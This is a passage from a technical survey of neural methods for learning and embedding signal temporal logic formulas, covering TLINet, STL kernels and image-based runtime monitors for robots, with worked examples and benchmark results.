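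When the network is itself a formula, people supply labelled signals, such as recordings of healthy and faulty machines, and training finds a formula that the healthy signals satisfy and the faulty ones violate. Researchers call this temporal logic inference. With a specification loss, by contrast, people write the formula and training fits a network to it.

The argument for this design is that people can read the classifier itself. Explaining an ordinary network requires a second procedure, which may describe the network wrongly. With a learned formula, an engineer can see that it compares the gap with 5 metres, decide that the threshold should be 6, and change it. Existing monitors and verification tools accept STL formulas as input, so they can use the learned formula directly. The formula is also small. One with two simple conditions may have two thresholds and four time limits, while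 a recurrent network often has thousands of weights.

Earlier researchers learned formulas by searching through candidates or growing decision trees. In *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, Fronda and Abbas (2022) argue that a formula's structure, meaning the choice and order of its operators, is harder to learn than its numbers. With N two-way choices there are up to 2^N structures, so 20 choices can give more than a million. A network can represent all of them at once and let gradient descent adjust the choices and the numbers together, though the first networks of this kind learned much less.

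### Weighted formulas

Yan and Julius (2021), in *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, required the user to fix the operators and the time interval. Training then learned the predicate and an importance weight for each moment. For "always", the network computes

score = Σ wᵢsᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢsᵢ

where rᵢ is the margin at moment i, wᵢ is the importance weight, and sᵢ is proportional to exp(−rᵢ/σ), so low margins count most. With equal weights and a very small σ, the score approaches the ordinary minimum.

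For the car's margins of +7, +4, +1, −1 and +2 metres, equal weights and σ = 1 give a score of −0.62, whereas the exact score is −1. If training reduces the weight of second 3 to zero, the score becomes +1.37 and the network no longer detects the violation. The formula "always in [0,4], distance at least 5" therefore only partly describes the classifier, which also depends on the weights.

Yan and Julius tested their network on detecting when an office was occupied from measurements of temperature, humidity, light and carbon dioxide. They cut the data into 16-minute segments, 744 for training and 186 for testing, and fixed the formula's structure as "always in [0,15]" followed by one predicate. The network misclassified one test segment, an accuracy of 99.46 percent, while four standard methods classified every segment correctly. Training took 0.385 seconds, compared with 269.7 seconds for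 an earlier optimisation method for ordinary STL formulas.

The learned predicate combines five measurements, but four of them have coefficients so small that they hardly matter in an ordinary room. The formula therefore mostly depends on whether the light reading stays at or above about 131 throughout the 16 minutes. The network has learned to treat the office as occupied when the lights are on. A reader can see from the formula that this will fail if, for example, the last person to leave forgets to turn them off. This flaw would be much harder to see in the weights of a recurrent network.

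Keeping only the largest eight of the 16 importance weights left the accuracy unchanged, while keeping only two increased the number of mistakes from one to three.

In *Weighted Graph-Based Signal Temporal Logic Inference Using Neural Networks*, Baharisangari, Hirota and colleagues (2021) extended weighted formulas to data from several connected places. They trained one network to learn the operators, then a second to learn the parameters, and tested the method on COVID-19 and rainfall data.

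### Learning when to look: the bearing-fault network

A fixed time interval seriously restricts machine diagnosis, because engineers may not know in advance which part of a signal reveals a fault. In *Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) learn the interval during training. A small network inside each temporal neuron takes the margins as input and outputs the start and length of a window, both rounded to whole steps.

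The number of neurons can change too. Training starts with a single temporal neuron and adds another whenever the error is above a set limit. Each added neuron is of a random type, drawn from "always", "eventually", "always eventually" and "eventually always". Training also removes connections whose weights fall below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues used a test rig with damaged bearings, in which an electrical discharge had cut a small pit into the inner ring, the outer ring or a rolling element. They collected 220 vibration recordings for each of these faults and 220 for normal bearings, 880 in total. Before training they converted each recording of 1,024 readings into 128 values that describe its energy at different frequencies. A separate network then learned each condition from 110 examples of it and 90 of the other three. For the inner-ring fault, it produced:

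F[0,5] G[58,66](x ≥ 0.05) ∧ G[14,31](x < 0.3) ∧ G[45,52](x < 0.04)

None of the four networks made an error on its training data. On the test data, the networks for inner-ring faults and normal bearings again made none, and the other two each had an error rate of 4.5 percent. Chen and colleagues also compared training speed with two earlier logic-based methods on the rolling-element fault. After 20 minutes, their network had an error rate of 5 percent, compared with 31 and 32 percent for the earlier methods. It reached zero by 40 minutes. By 80 minutes, one of the earlier methods had also reached zero, and the other was at 1.5 percent.

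The formula's intervals refer to positions in a list of frequencies, not to times, so "always in [14,31]" means "at all of these frequencies". Chen and colleagues left the importance weights out of the printed formulas because they say the weights do not help to interpret the faults. They argue that their weights preserve the sign of the score, and so the verdict. But the size of the network's score does not show how strongly a signal satisfies the formula. To measure that, an engineer must recalculate the robustness without the weights.

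### Learning how the parts combine: NN-TLI

The window in the bearing network depends on the input signal. In *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) object that the final formula can therefore differ between signals. Their network, NN-TLI, learns a start and an end for each temporal operator and applies them to every signal. NN-TLI also has no importance weights, so none are left out of the printed formula.

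NN-TLI learns how to combine its subformulas by means of a table of gates, each open (1) or closed (0). The columns stand for subformulas. Within a row, "and" joins the subformulas whose gates are open, and "or" joins the rows:

| | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ | φ₄ | φ₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table gives the formula (φ₁ and φ₂) or (φ₂ and φ₃ and φ₄), which omits the fifth subformula and the third row. After training, a simple procedure closes each open gate in turn and leaves it closed if the error rate stays the same.

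Li and colleagues first tested NN-TLI on simulated driving, with 2,000 paths for each of six behaviours. To separate cars that go straight from cars that overtake, it learned "always in [0,39], x > −1.97". The car's lane runs from −2 to 2, so the formula means the car never crosses into the next lane. The learned threshold is 0.03 from the actual edge.

They then used a benchmark about ships approaching a port. Normal ships sail between a peninsula and an island and continue to the port, while abnormal ones turn towards the island or go back out to sea. In 12 seconds NN-TLI found a formula that made no errors:

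G[9,14](y > 23.37) ∧ F[60,60](x < 27.96)

The first part requires the ship to stay away from the island between steps 9 and 14, and the second requires it to be at the port at step 60. Each part uses only one temporal operator because NN-TLI cannot put one inside another. It therefore cannot learn the "eventually, always" circuit requirement from the first section, or any rule that something must keep recurring.

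### Inside TLINet

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *TLINet*, removed this restriction and also let training choose each operator. Engineers decide how many layers the network has, what type each layer is and how many modules it contains. Training sets everything else. One formula that Li and colleagues use to illustrate the network is

G[0,10] F[3,7](x < −0.7)

or, in words, "always in [0,10], eventually in [3,7], x below −0.7". At each starting step from 0 to 10, x must fall below −0.7 at some point 3 to 7 steps later. This amounts to a rule about steps 3 to 17: any five readings in a row must include at least one below −0.7.

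**The predicate module** multiplies each measurement by a learned coefficient, adds the results and subtracts a learned threshold to get a margin, a·s(t) − b. For x < −0.7, the coefficient is −1 and the threshold is 0.7, so a reading of −1 has a margin of +0.3 and a reading of −0.5 has a margin of −0.2. For the car's rule, the module could take the positions of both cars, with coefficients of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 5. The module calculates a margin for every step and passes on the whole list.

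**The temporal module** has to turn two learned endpoints, t₁ and t₂, into a window. A window that simply includes or excludes each step gives no useful gradient, because moving an endpoint slightly usually changes nothing. TLINet instead gives step t the weight

(1/η) · min( ReLU(t − t₁ + η) − ReLU(t − t₁), ReLU(t₂ + η − t) − ReLU(t₂ − t) )

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and η sets how gradually the window begins and ends. Suppose that during training t₁ is 2.6, t₂ is 7 and η is 1. Steps 3 to 7 then have weight 1, step 2 has weight 0.4, and all other steps have weight 0. If including step 2 makes the classification worse, the gradient pushes t₁ up towards 3, where the weight of step 2 reaches zero. This takes two parameters however long the signal is. A separate weight for every step would need many more and could leave several windows for one operator, which STL has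 no way to write.

A nested operator may also need margins for times after the signal ends. TLINet fills these places with the lowest margin in the list, which does not change the maximum.

**The switch** chooses between "always" and "eventually" by means of a number κ that is either 1 or −1:

κ · max(κ · margins)

When κ is 1, this is the maximum, which means "eventually". When κ is −1, it flips the signs before and after taking the maximum, which gives the minimum and so means "always". The car's margins give +7 in the first case and −1 in the second. The same switch chooses between "or" and "and" in the Boolean modules.

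κ must be either −1 or 1, so gradient descent cannot adjust it gradually. TLINet instead learns a probability and sets κ to 1 when the probability is at least 0.5 and to −1 otherwise. The gradient of this rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass skips the step and applies the gradient directly to the probability, a method called the straight-through estimator.

The gates in a Boolean module include or drop each subformula, also using learned probabilities with a cut-off at 0.5. In training, TLINet replaces the maximum with two approximations, sparse softmax and averaged max, whose effect on the formula's meaning is a separate question.

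One form of the loss combines these parts:

L = exp(−c·r) + λ₁ · (number of open gates) + λ₂ · Σ p(1 − p)

The label c is 1 for signals that should satisfy the formula and −1 for the rest, and r is the network's robustness score. A signal with label 1 adds 0.14 to the loss if its score is +2 and 2.72 if its score is −1. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds λ₁ for each open gate, so training tends to close a gate unless its subformula reduces the classification loss by more than λ₁. The last term pushes each gate's probability p towards 0 or 1, because the term is larger at p = 0.5 than at 0.05 or 0.95.

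After training, decoding turns the parameters into text. The network in the example has two predicate modules, two temporal layers with two modules each, a Boolean layer with two modules and a final one with a single module. The decoding could run like this, from the output backwards:

1. The final Boolean module has one open gate. An "and" or "or" of a single subformula is just that subformula, so the operator disappears.
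2. The Boolean module behind that gate also has one open gate, and its operator disappears too.
3. The outer temporal module has κ = −1 and endpoints 0 and 10, which gives "always in [0,10]".
4. The inner temporal module has κ = 1 and endpoints 3 and 7, which gives "eventually in [3,7]".
5. The predicate module has coefficient −1 and threshold 0.7, which gives "x below −0.7".

The remaining modules have closed gates and do not appear in the formula, so a large network can produce a short formula.

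### How well TLINet classifies

Li and colleagues trained three TLINets of increasing size on the ship benchmark, which has 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal routes. They compared the results with a recurrent network (an LSTM) and three older methods of learning formulas:

| Method | Error rate | Training time | Threshold conditions in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLINet, three sizes | 0% | 27, 103 and 129 seconds | 2 |
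| LSTM | 0% | 19 seconds | no formula |
| Boosted decision trees | 1% | 1,996 seconds | 3 |
| Single decision tree | 1.95% | 140 seconds | 7 |
| Search over a graph of formulas | 8.85% | 996 seconds | 2 |

The readable networks were as accurate as the LSTM here but slower to train. They compare better with the older formula-learning methods, although some of the rival formulas come from earlier papers, so part of the difference in time may be due to hardware. The benchmark is also easy, since two threshold conditions are enough to solve it.

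The second test was harder to describe in a formula. A simulated robot had to reach a target box without touching an obstacle, and 2,000 paths showed successes and failures. In 122 seconds, a five-layer TLINet found an error-free formula with eight threshold conditions. The part about the obstacle is

G[1,49](x < 3.01 ∨ x > 6.00 ∨ y < 3.14 ∨ y > 4.97)

which describes the outside of a rectangle. Training had only labelled paths to work from, yet the formula marks out a region that an engineer could compare with a map.

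In the third test, TLINet had to distinguish waves with a period of 20 steps from waves with a period of 40, which requires nested operators. Li and colleagues trained it five times on different parts of the data. Training took 229 seconds on average, and all five formulas classified the held-out waves without error. With noise added to the signals, the average error was 0.9 percent.

### Different formulas for the same data

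The three TLINets trained on the ship benchmark all had an error rate of zero, but they produced different formulas:

| Network | Formula |
|---|---|
| TLINet-1 | F[55,60](x < 25.89) ∧ G[0,16](y > 23.77) |
| TLINet-2 | F[58,60](x < 31.00) ∧ G[10,16](y > 24.60) |
| TLINet-3 | F[49,55](x < 37.05) ∧ G[11,14](y > 23.71) |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the three formulas are similar, since each requires the ship to reach the port eventually and stay clear of the island. However, they would behave differently as monitors. A ship at y = 22 at step 5 violates the first formula, while the other two do not check that step. A ship that stays at x = 35 from step 49 onwards can satisfy only the third. The training data cannot show which formula is right, because all three separate the two groups perfectly.

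The wave formulas show a more serious version of the problem. Three of the five require the wave to keep falling below a level near zero, and two require it to keep rising above one. One of them is

G[0,31] F[8,20](y < −0.08)

Li and colleagues read this formula as describing a signal that periodically drops below −0.08, but a signal that stays at −1 also satisfies it. None of the training signals was constant, so the formula did not need to exclude that case. If engineers used it to monitor a machine, a sensor stuck at −1 would pass as healthy.

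The same thing happened with a more realistic task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, used TLINet to describe a simulated robot arm that had to put block A and then block B into a basket without breaking a constraint on its movement. The network produced the following formula, in which x₁ and y₁ give the position of block A:

G[24,38](112.10 < x₁ < 146.98 ∧ 63.74 < y₁ < 88.83)

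The formula requires block A to be inside a certain rectangle during the second half of the run and does not mention block B. Li and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of A alone is enough to classify the runs accurately, and the error rate on test data was only 2.18 percent. But a robot that put A in the basket and left B on the table would satisfy the formula, so the formula would be a poor specification of the task.

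Classification requires only some difference between the two groups, while a specification must also exclude failures that nobody has recorded. The sparsity penalty makes this problem worse because it removes any condition that the training data do not need. Better data can help, as Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*. They trained a formula network on true-or-false traces from known formulas, so they could check the learned formula against the correct one. With purely random traces, learning methods reliably found shortcuts that missed the intended formula. Results became much more reliable when they added traces chosen to distinguish the intended formula from simpler alternatives. Such traces are easy to choose when the correct formula is already known. Otherwise, people have to notice what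 a formula leaves out, and experiments with human readers test how well they do so.

### Accuracy, confidence and satisfaction

Much of the work since 2024 has tried to add statistical guarantees to learned formulas. The robot-arm study used conformal prediction, which gives each signal a set of possible labels instead of a single one. If new signals come from the same source as the examples used for calibration, the set contains the true label with a probability the user chooses, such as 95 percent. A set with both labels means the classification is uncertain.

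Researchers usually apply this method after training, but Li and colleagues built a smooth version into the training loss. This reduced TLINet's error rate from 5.38 to 2.18 percent in the two-block task. In a simpler task with one block, the error rate fell from 1.25 to 0.5 percent, a difference of about three in 400 test runs. The guarantee concerns the labels and does not help with block B, because a formula can reliably predict the label for a reason that has little to do with the task.

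A machine in use may also produce signals unlike those in the laboratory. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) refine the learned formula on a small set of signals from actual use. They then estimate how likely each type of signal is in the new setting and weight the calibration accordingly.

In October 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues identified a gap between accuracy and meaning when there are more than two classes, in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*. Their network learns several formulas, and a fixed table specifies which formulas each class must satisfy and which it must violate. The network assigns a signal to the class with the smallest total disagreement.

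Suppose that class A must satisfy two formulas and class B must violate both. A signal from class A scores +2 on the first formula and −0.5 on the second. Its disagreement is 0.5 with A and 2 with B, so the network correctly chooses A. But the signal violates the second formula, so an engineer who read that "class A satisfies both" would wrongly conclude that this signal does. In experiments with ships, artificial signals and robot arms, Wang and colleagues found that classification accuracy and formula satisfaction could differ. They propose reporting, alongside accuracy, how often signals satisfy the formulas required of their class.

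Wang and colleagues also adjust the thresholds after training so that signals satisfy the formulas by only a small margin. For example, if every normal ship gets below x = 25, a formula with the condition x < 37 is looser than the data require. But each threshold applies to all signals, so tightening it to fit typical signals can make others violate the formula. They found that the balance between tightening the formulas and keeping them satisfied depends on the data.

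Other researchers have since applied TLINet to communication systems. *Analysis and Detection of RIS-based Spoofing in Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)* (2025) uses it to detect deception in radio systems that both communicate and sense their surroundings. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) combines it with conformal prediction to derive measurable targets from general requirements for a communication network.

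### What the layers cannot express

A formula network can learn only what its layers can represent. TLINet has no module for "until", so it cannot learn a rule such as "stay below 30 until the road is clear". GradSTL, the tool by Chevallier and colleagues, covers all of STL, but it evaluates a formula that people supply and does not search for its structure.

The obstacle is not one of principle, since Walke and colleagues include "until" in their network for true-or-false traces. It works through a trace from the last step to the first. To compute "a until b", a neuron outputs 1 at step t if

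a(t) + 2·b(t) + output(t + 1) ≥ 1.5

and 0 otherwise. If b is true, the sum is at least 2 and the rule holds immediately. If only a is true, the sum reaches 2 only when the rule also holds at the next step. Other weights give "always", "eventually" and "next", so one type of neuron can learn any of these operators.

This flexibility makes the formula harder to extract. Walke and colleagues harden the trained network, which means rounding its continuous parameters so that it becomes exact logic. Hardening lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point. They then write out each neuron's behaviour as a truth table and turn the table into a formula. A neuron with two inputs needs a table of 32 rows, and one with five inputs needs 2,048. The initial formulas averaged more than 3 million symbols, which two simplification programs reduced to 650 and then to 17.

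The network remained accurate on random formulas of up to 15 symbols, even when 1 percent of the labels were wrong. An exact solver failed to finish within five minutes on most formulas with more than 3 symbols. But some of the network's formulas were far too long to read, including one for the short target "a, or always not c". Walke and colleagues considered formulas longer than 25 symbols unreadable and discarded them.

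TLINet's predicates are also linear, so they can add and subtract measurements but cannot multiply or square them. They cannot directly express a rule that the gap must exceed the braking distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Engineers can supply the squared speed as an extra measurement, but only if they already know that it matters. The learned formulas in the published examples are simpler still, comparing one measurement at a time with a threshold. None of them uses raw images. For the robot arm, Li and colleagues discarded the camera data and used only coordinates, and Chen and colleagues used conventional signal processing to prepare the bearing data.

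Finally, engineers must fix the network's depth before training. A TLINet with two temporal layers cannot learn a formula with three nested temporal operators, however much data it has. Extra layers do less harm, because an operator with the interval [0,0] changes nothing and training can close unused gates, but they make training slower. On the ship benchmark, the largest TLINet took almost five times as long as the smallest to find an equally short formula. Methods that search through formulas of any structure avoid this restriction but quickly become slow. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) describes considerable progress in learning formulas without a template, but concludes that current methods often scale badly or can express only some kinds of formula.

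## Placing specifications and behaviour in one vector space

Some researchers turn formulas and observations into vectors to try to avoid the named measurements and fixed depth that formula networks such as TLINet require. A vector is a list of numbers, which a computer can treat as a point in a space. If nearby points have similar meanings, software can measure the distances between them to compare formulas, search for new ones and judge camera images.

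The case for this approach is strongest with images. If a robot arm must not drop an object before reaching a box, an STL rule needs a predicate for "the gripper is holding the object", but a camera provides no such measurement. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers must then add a separate detector, which makes errors of its own, and may need another for a rule about dropping. Networks trained on large image collections already place similar scenes close together, so an engineer could supply a photograph of the gripper holding the object and measure how close the current image is to it.

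Formulas are hard to place in a vector space because their text is a poor guide to their meaning. "Always, eventually φ" requires φ to keep recurring, while "eventually, always φ", which contains the same symbols, requires φ to become permanent. "Always φ" and "not eventually not φ" mean the same thing despite looking different. Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* that a space organised by meaning could also help repair specifications. If an engineer has translated an English requirement badly, the simple formula closest to theirs may be the one they intended.

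### The STL kernel

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two objects are. Bortolussi, Gallo and Nenzi (2020), in *A kernel function for Signal Temporal Logic formulae*, defined one that ignores a formula's text and looks only at its robustness on many signals:

k(φ, ψ) = ∫ ρ(φ, ξ) · ρ(ψ, ξ) dμ₀(ξ)

Here ξ is a signal, μ₀ is the probability distribution over signals, and the integral is the average product of the two formulas' robustness values under μ₀. The product is positive when a signal satisfies both formulas or violates both, and negative when it satisfies only one. In effect, each signal is an axis of the space, and a formula's robustness on that signal is its coordinate on that axis.

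A computer estimates the integral by drawing a limited number of signals. With three short drives, the calculation for "always in [0,4], distance at least 5" (φ) and "distance at least 5 at second 4" (ψ) looks like this:

| Distances (metres) | ρ(φ) | ρ(ψ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 9, 6, 4, 7 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| 8, 8, 9, 9, 8 | +3 | +3 | +9 |
| 9, 8, 6, 4, 3 | −2 | −2 | +4 |

The products add up to 11, so their average is 3.67. That number would grow if the drives had larger margins, so the next step divides the sum by the lengths of the two columns of robustness values, √14 and √17. The result is 0.71, where 1 would mean the columns are proportional. Finally, exp(−(1 − 0.71)/0.2) lowers the score to 0.24, so that only formulas with nearly identical behaviour score close to 1. Bortolussi and colleagues found that such an exponential step made predictions about three times as accurate.

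The result depends on which signals the computer draws, and there is no standard way to draw a random signal. Bortolussi and colleagues chose a distribution that favours simple signals. Each signal starts at a random value, moves a random total amount, and has a 10 percent chance of reversing direction at each step. Most values lie between −3 and 3, so users must first rescale their data to that range. The conditions x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 are both false on almost every such signal, and the kernel treats them as nearly the same once it limits the influence of extreme margins.

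Saveri, Nenzi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *stl2vec* that formulas which differ only on a few complicated signals count as essentially equivalent. This is a serious weakness for safety rules. Suppose every robustness value is +1 or −1 and two formulas disagree on 10 of 10,000 signals. Their similarity is 0.998 before the exponential step and 0.99 after it. If those 10 signals are the emergency stops, the formulas are at almost the same point in the space even though they are very different monitors. Engineers can replace the random signals with recordings from their own system, but this helps only if the recordings include enough emergencies.

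### Predicting and searching with formula vectors

The kernel works well for estimating how a system behaves on average. Bortolussi and colleagues took 1,000 random formulas with known robustness and predicted the robustness of new formulas from their similarity to these. For single signals, the prediction had the correct sign more than 96 percent of the time, and most errors were on formulas with robustness near zero. For the probability that a random signal satisfies a formula, the typical error was below 1 percent of the true value. A buyer could use this method to estimate whether a machine meets a new requirement from the maker's figures for standard ones, without running the machine. The evidence for this accuracy is experimental, and the theoretical guarantee would require about 650,000 known formulas to keep the error rate on new formulas within 5 percentage points of the error rate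 on the known ones.

Saveri and colleagues compressed the kernel's output into short vectors and interpreted some of the numbers in them. For formulas with three variables, 10 numbers capture about 95 percent of the variation. The first number tracks the formula's median robustness, so it indicates how easy the formula is to satisfy. This number was −0.064 for a formula that no signal can satisfy and +0.059 for one that every signal satisfies. Other numbers reflect how much each variable matters.

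They then gave such vectors to a network that generates artificial records of an epidemic, so that the records would satisfy a chosen formula. For the median test formula, 95 percent of the generated records satisfied it. However, a quarter of the formulas had an average robustness of −0.62 or lower, compared with −0.51 or lower without guidance. Some of these random formulas may be impossible to satisfy, but the vector does not guarantee that the records satisfy the formula.

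Vectors also allow software to search for a formula without fixing its structure first. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (Saveri and Bortolussi, 2024) looks for a formula that normal signals satisfy and abnormal ones violate. An optimisation method picks a point in the space, a database of millions of formulas returns the nearest one, and that formula's score on the data guides the next pick. The database favours short formulas because they are easier to read. The classifier STELLE uses the same kernel.

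### From a formula to a vector and back

The kernel has to evaluate every formula on thousands of signals. In *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces*, Candussio, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to skip this work. It reads the text of a formula and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers in a single pass. Training compares formulas in pairs and minimises

L = average of w · (K − S)²

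where K is the kernel's similarity for a pair, S is the similarity of the network's two vectors, and the weight w is larger for pairs on which the network is further off. Candussio and colleagues trained it on 3.3 million formulas, many of them rewritten versions of others with changed numbers, a changed structure or both. This forces the network to distinguish a new wording from a new meaning.

The average similarities on test pairs show that it mostly succeeded:

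| Pairs of formulas | Kernel | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Random, not equivalent | 0.170 | 0.182 |
| Similar text, different meaning | 0.225 | 0.308 |

The transformer somewhat overestimates the similarity of formulas with similar wording. The kernel should score equivalent pairs at exactly 1, and the rewriting rules may explain why its scores fall short. Candussio and colleagues list a rule that turns φ into "φ until ψ" as preserving meaning, but in general it does not, because a signal can satisfy the new formula without satisfying φ if ψ is true from the start.

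The transformer's speed advantage depends on how many signals the kernel uses. With 8,000 signals, the kernel took 17 seconds to compute vectors for 2,000 formulas and 132 seconds to compare all pairs, while the transformer needed a little over 2 seconds for either task. With 500 signals, the two methods computed the vectors equally fast. The transformer's vectors lose some accuracy. When Candussio and colleagues trained a small network to predict how often random signals satisfy a formula, its average error was 6.2 percentage points with the transformer's vectors and 2.3 with the kernel's.

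A vector is useful to an engineer only if software can turn it back into a formula. No method can recover a formula's original text from the kernel's output, because equivalent formulas share the same vector. In *Bridging Logic and Learning*, Candussio, Saveri and colleagues (2025) therefore aim to recover any formula with the same meaning. Their decoder is a transformer that writes a formula one symbol at a time from a vocabulary of 35, using the vector at each step. They trained it on 78,000 formulas and tested it on 3,000 others by comparing the original and recovered formulas on a fixed set of signals.

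For the median formula, the robustness values of the original and decoded versions had a cosine similarity of 0.985, where 1 is the maximum, and their verdicts differed on 2.7 percent of signals. Using the nearest formula in Saveri and Bortolussi's database instead gave different verdicts on 9.1 percent. However, the database lookup did better on formulas nested more deeply than most of the decoder's training data. The decoder also tended to produce simpler formulas than the originals.

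Neither transformer study reports how often the recovered formula is exactly equivalent to the original. In the 2025 results, at most about a quarter could have been equivalent, because for three quarters of the formulas the two versions gave different verdicts on at least 0.7 percent of signals. For a quarter of the formulas, the verdicts differed on at least 10.9 percent. A decoder for the 2026 transformer's vectors, trained for much less time, reached a median cosine similarity of 0.869. An engineer can use a recovered formula as a suggestion, but must check it before it replaces the original in a monitor.

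The loss matters less in a search, because the software scores each recovered formula directly on the data. When Candussio and colleagues used their decoder to search for formulas in 2025, it found short ones for four standard data sets, and the larger model took about five minutes. On recordings of a train's cruise control, one version of the decoder produced a formula requiring a measurement to stay at or below 24.64 from time 13 onwards, while another required it to stay below 1.538 from time 16 onwards. Both formulas classified the test recordings without error in their best runs, so, as with TLINet's three ship formulas, the data were not enough to establish which rule was right.

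### Embedding Temporal Logic

The kernel compares formulas but still computes their robustness from named measurements. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), which Kapoor and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replaces those measurements with images. An embedding is the vector that a trained network, the encoder, produces for an image. A monitor in ETL works in four steps:

1. **Encode.** An engineer chooses one or more reference images of a situation, and the encoder turns them into vectors. While the robot runs, the encoder does the same with each new camera image.
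2. **Measure.** The monitor computes the distance from the new vector to the nearest reference vector.
3. **Apply a threshold.** The predicate is true if the distance is at most ε. The difference between ε and the distance serves as its robustness.
4. **Evaluate the formula.** "Always", "eventually" and "until" then work as in linear temporal logic, with minimum and maximum for the robustness.

Kapoor and colleagues give an example in which the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the rule requires the object to remain ungrasped. Four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The first three images satisfy the predicate, but the fourth exceeds the threshold by about 0.02. The monitor therefore reports a violation at the fourth image, when the gripper has grasped the object.

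The monitor chooses between only two verdicts, based on the images so far. This works well enough for "always avoid the obstacle", since later images can't undo a violation. But for "eventually reach the goal", it reports a violation from the first image until the robot arrives. A third verdict, "not yet decided", would prevent these false alarms, and using embeddings does not rule it out.

### How well the monitors matched the true state

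Kapoor and colleagues first tested ETL on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The simulator provides the car's true position, so they could compare each verdict with that of an ordinary position-based rule. The encoder came from *AnySafe* (2025), a system that lets users specify a new safety constraint as an embedding while the robot is in use. The team used 40 of 100 drives to set the thresholds and the other 60 to test them.

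For reaching a goal, the monitor had a precision of 0.87, so 87 percent of the images it accepted showed the car at the goal. Its recall was 0.83, so it found 83 percent of the images that showed the car there. For the zone around an obstacle, recall was 0.94 but precision was only 0.69, so almost a third of its detections were false. In every test drive, the monitor also correctly recognised whether the car had visited one goal and then another.

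The monitor agreed with the position-based rule about whether the car was at the goal in 98.6 percent of images. But the precision and recall imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5 percent of images, so a monitor that always answered "no" would have agreed in about 95 percent.

The next tests used simulated robot arms that stacked blocks, sorted them by colour or placed an object behind a wall. Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two methods that learn what embeddings of successful runs look like and flag anything unusual. PCA-kmeans measures the distance to the nearest cluster of successful images, and logpZO estimates how unusual an image is. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are 1 for a perfect monitor:

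| Task | ETL, threshold chosen for best F1 | ETL, threshold chosen for recall | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Placing | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL's lead is small and disappears with the threshold meant for safety. ETL also has an advantage that the scores don't measure. An engineer can specify which situation to avoid and in what order events must occur, while the other two methods only flag what looks unusual.

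On five recordings of real robot arms, ETL recognised the phases of a task with an average F1 score of 0.813 and got their order right in four of the five. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small 2024 model that answers questions about images, scored 0.390 and got the order right in two. This is weak evidence of how ETL would compare with the much stronger models of late 2026.

In a further test on real recordings, Kapoor and colleagues selected 25 episodes in which a gripper grasps an object and then lets go, and used 15 for testing. The predicate for "released" had a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.162, because an open gripper looks much the same before grasping an object as after releasing it. The figures imply that the monitor labelled nearly every image "released". It still got the order right in all episodes, but when "released" is almost always true, any detected hold is enough to satisfy "hold,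 then release". Every selected episode contained this sequence, so a monitor that approved every episode would have scored just as well.

### What a distance between embeddings means

The formula "embedding distance is at most 0.409" has a meaning only for one encoder, one set of reference images and one distance measure, whereas "distance is at least 5 metres" means the same to anyone with a tape measure. If engineers retrain the encoder, the same embedding formula describes a different set of situations. If all the reference images show daylight, the formula may depend on the daylight as much as on the obstacle. The robustness value also loses its practical use, because nobody can say how much fog or camera shake a margin of 0.02 allows for.

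Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this. They write that closeness between embeddings may not match the distinctions a rule needs, and they list the predicates being hard to interpret as a limitation. For the real robot recordings, they used an encoder trained on the same collection because it separated the situations better than a general-purpose one. *AnySafe* trains the similarity measure itself, so that distances reflect the features that matter for failures.

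They reply that a conventional rule about camera images also relies on a learned detector, which can be just as fragile. That is true, but engineers can test a distance detector against a tape measure and replace it without changing the rule, whereas in ETL the encoder is part of the rule. ETL still has the problem of linking a symbol to what a network detects, known as symbol grounding, but the problem now lies in the choice of reference images and threshold.

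Calibration can make the threshold less arbitrary. Kapoor and colleagues take labelled runs and find the largest distance in each at which the predicate was true. They sort these distances and, for 40 runs and an error level of 10 percent, use the 37th smallest as the threshold. If a new run comes from the same source, the monitor has at least a 90 percent chance of detecting every moment at which the predicate is true.

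For the simulated car's goal, calibration raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. Calibration can also make the monitor less cautious. In the placing task, the threshold with the best F1 score had a recall of 0.999 for grasps, and calibration for 90 percent reduced it to 0.883.

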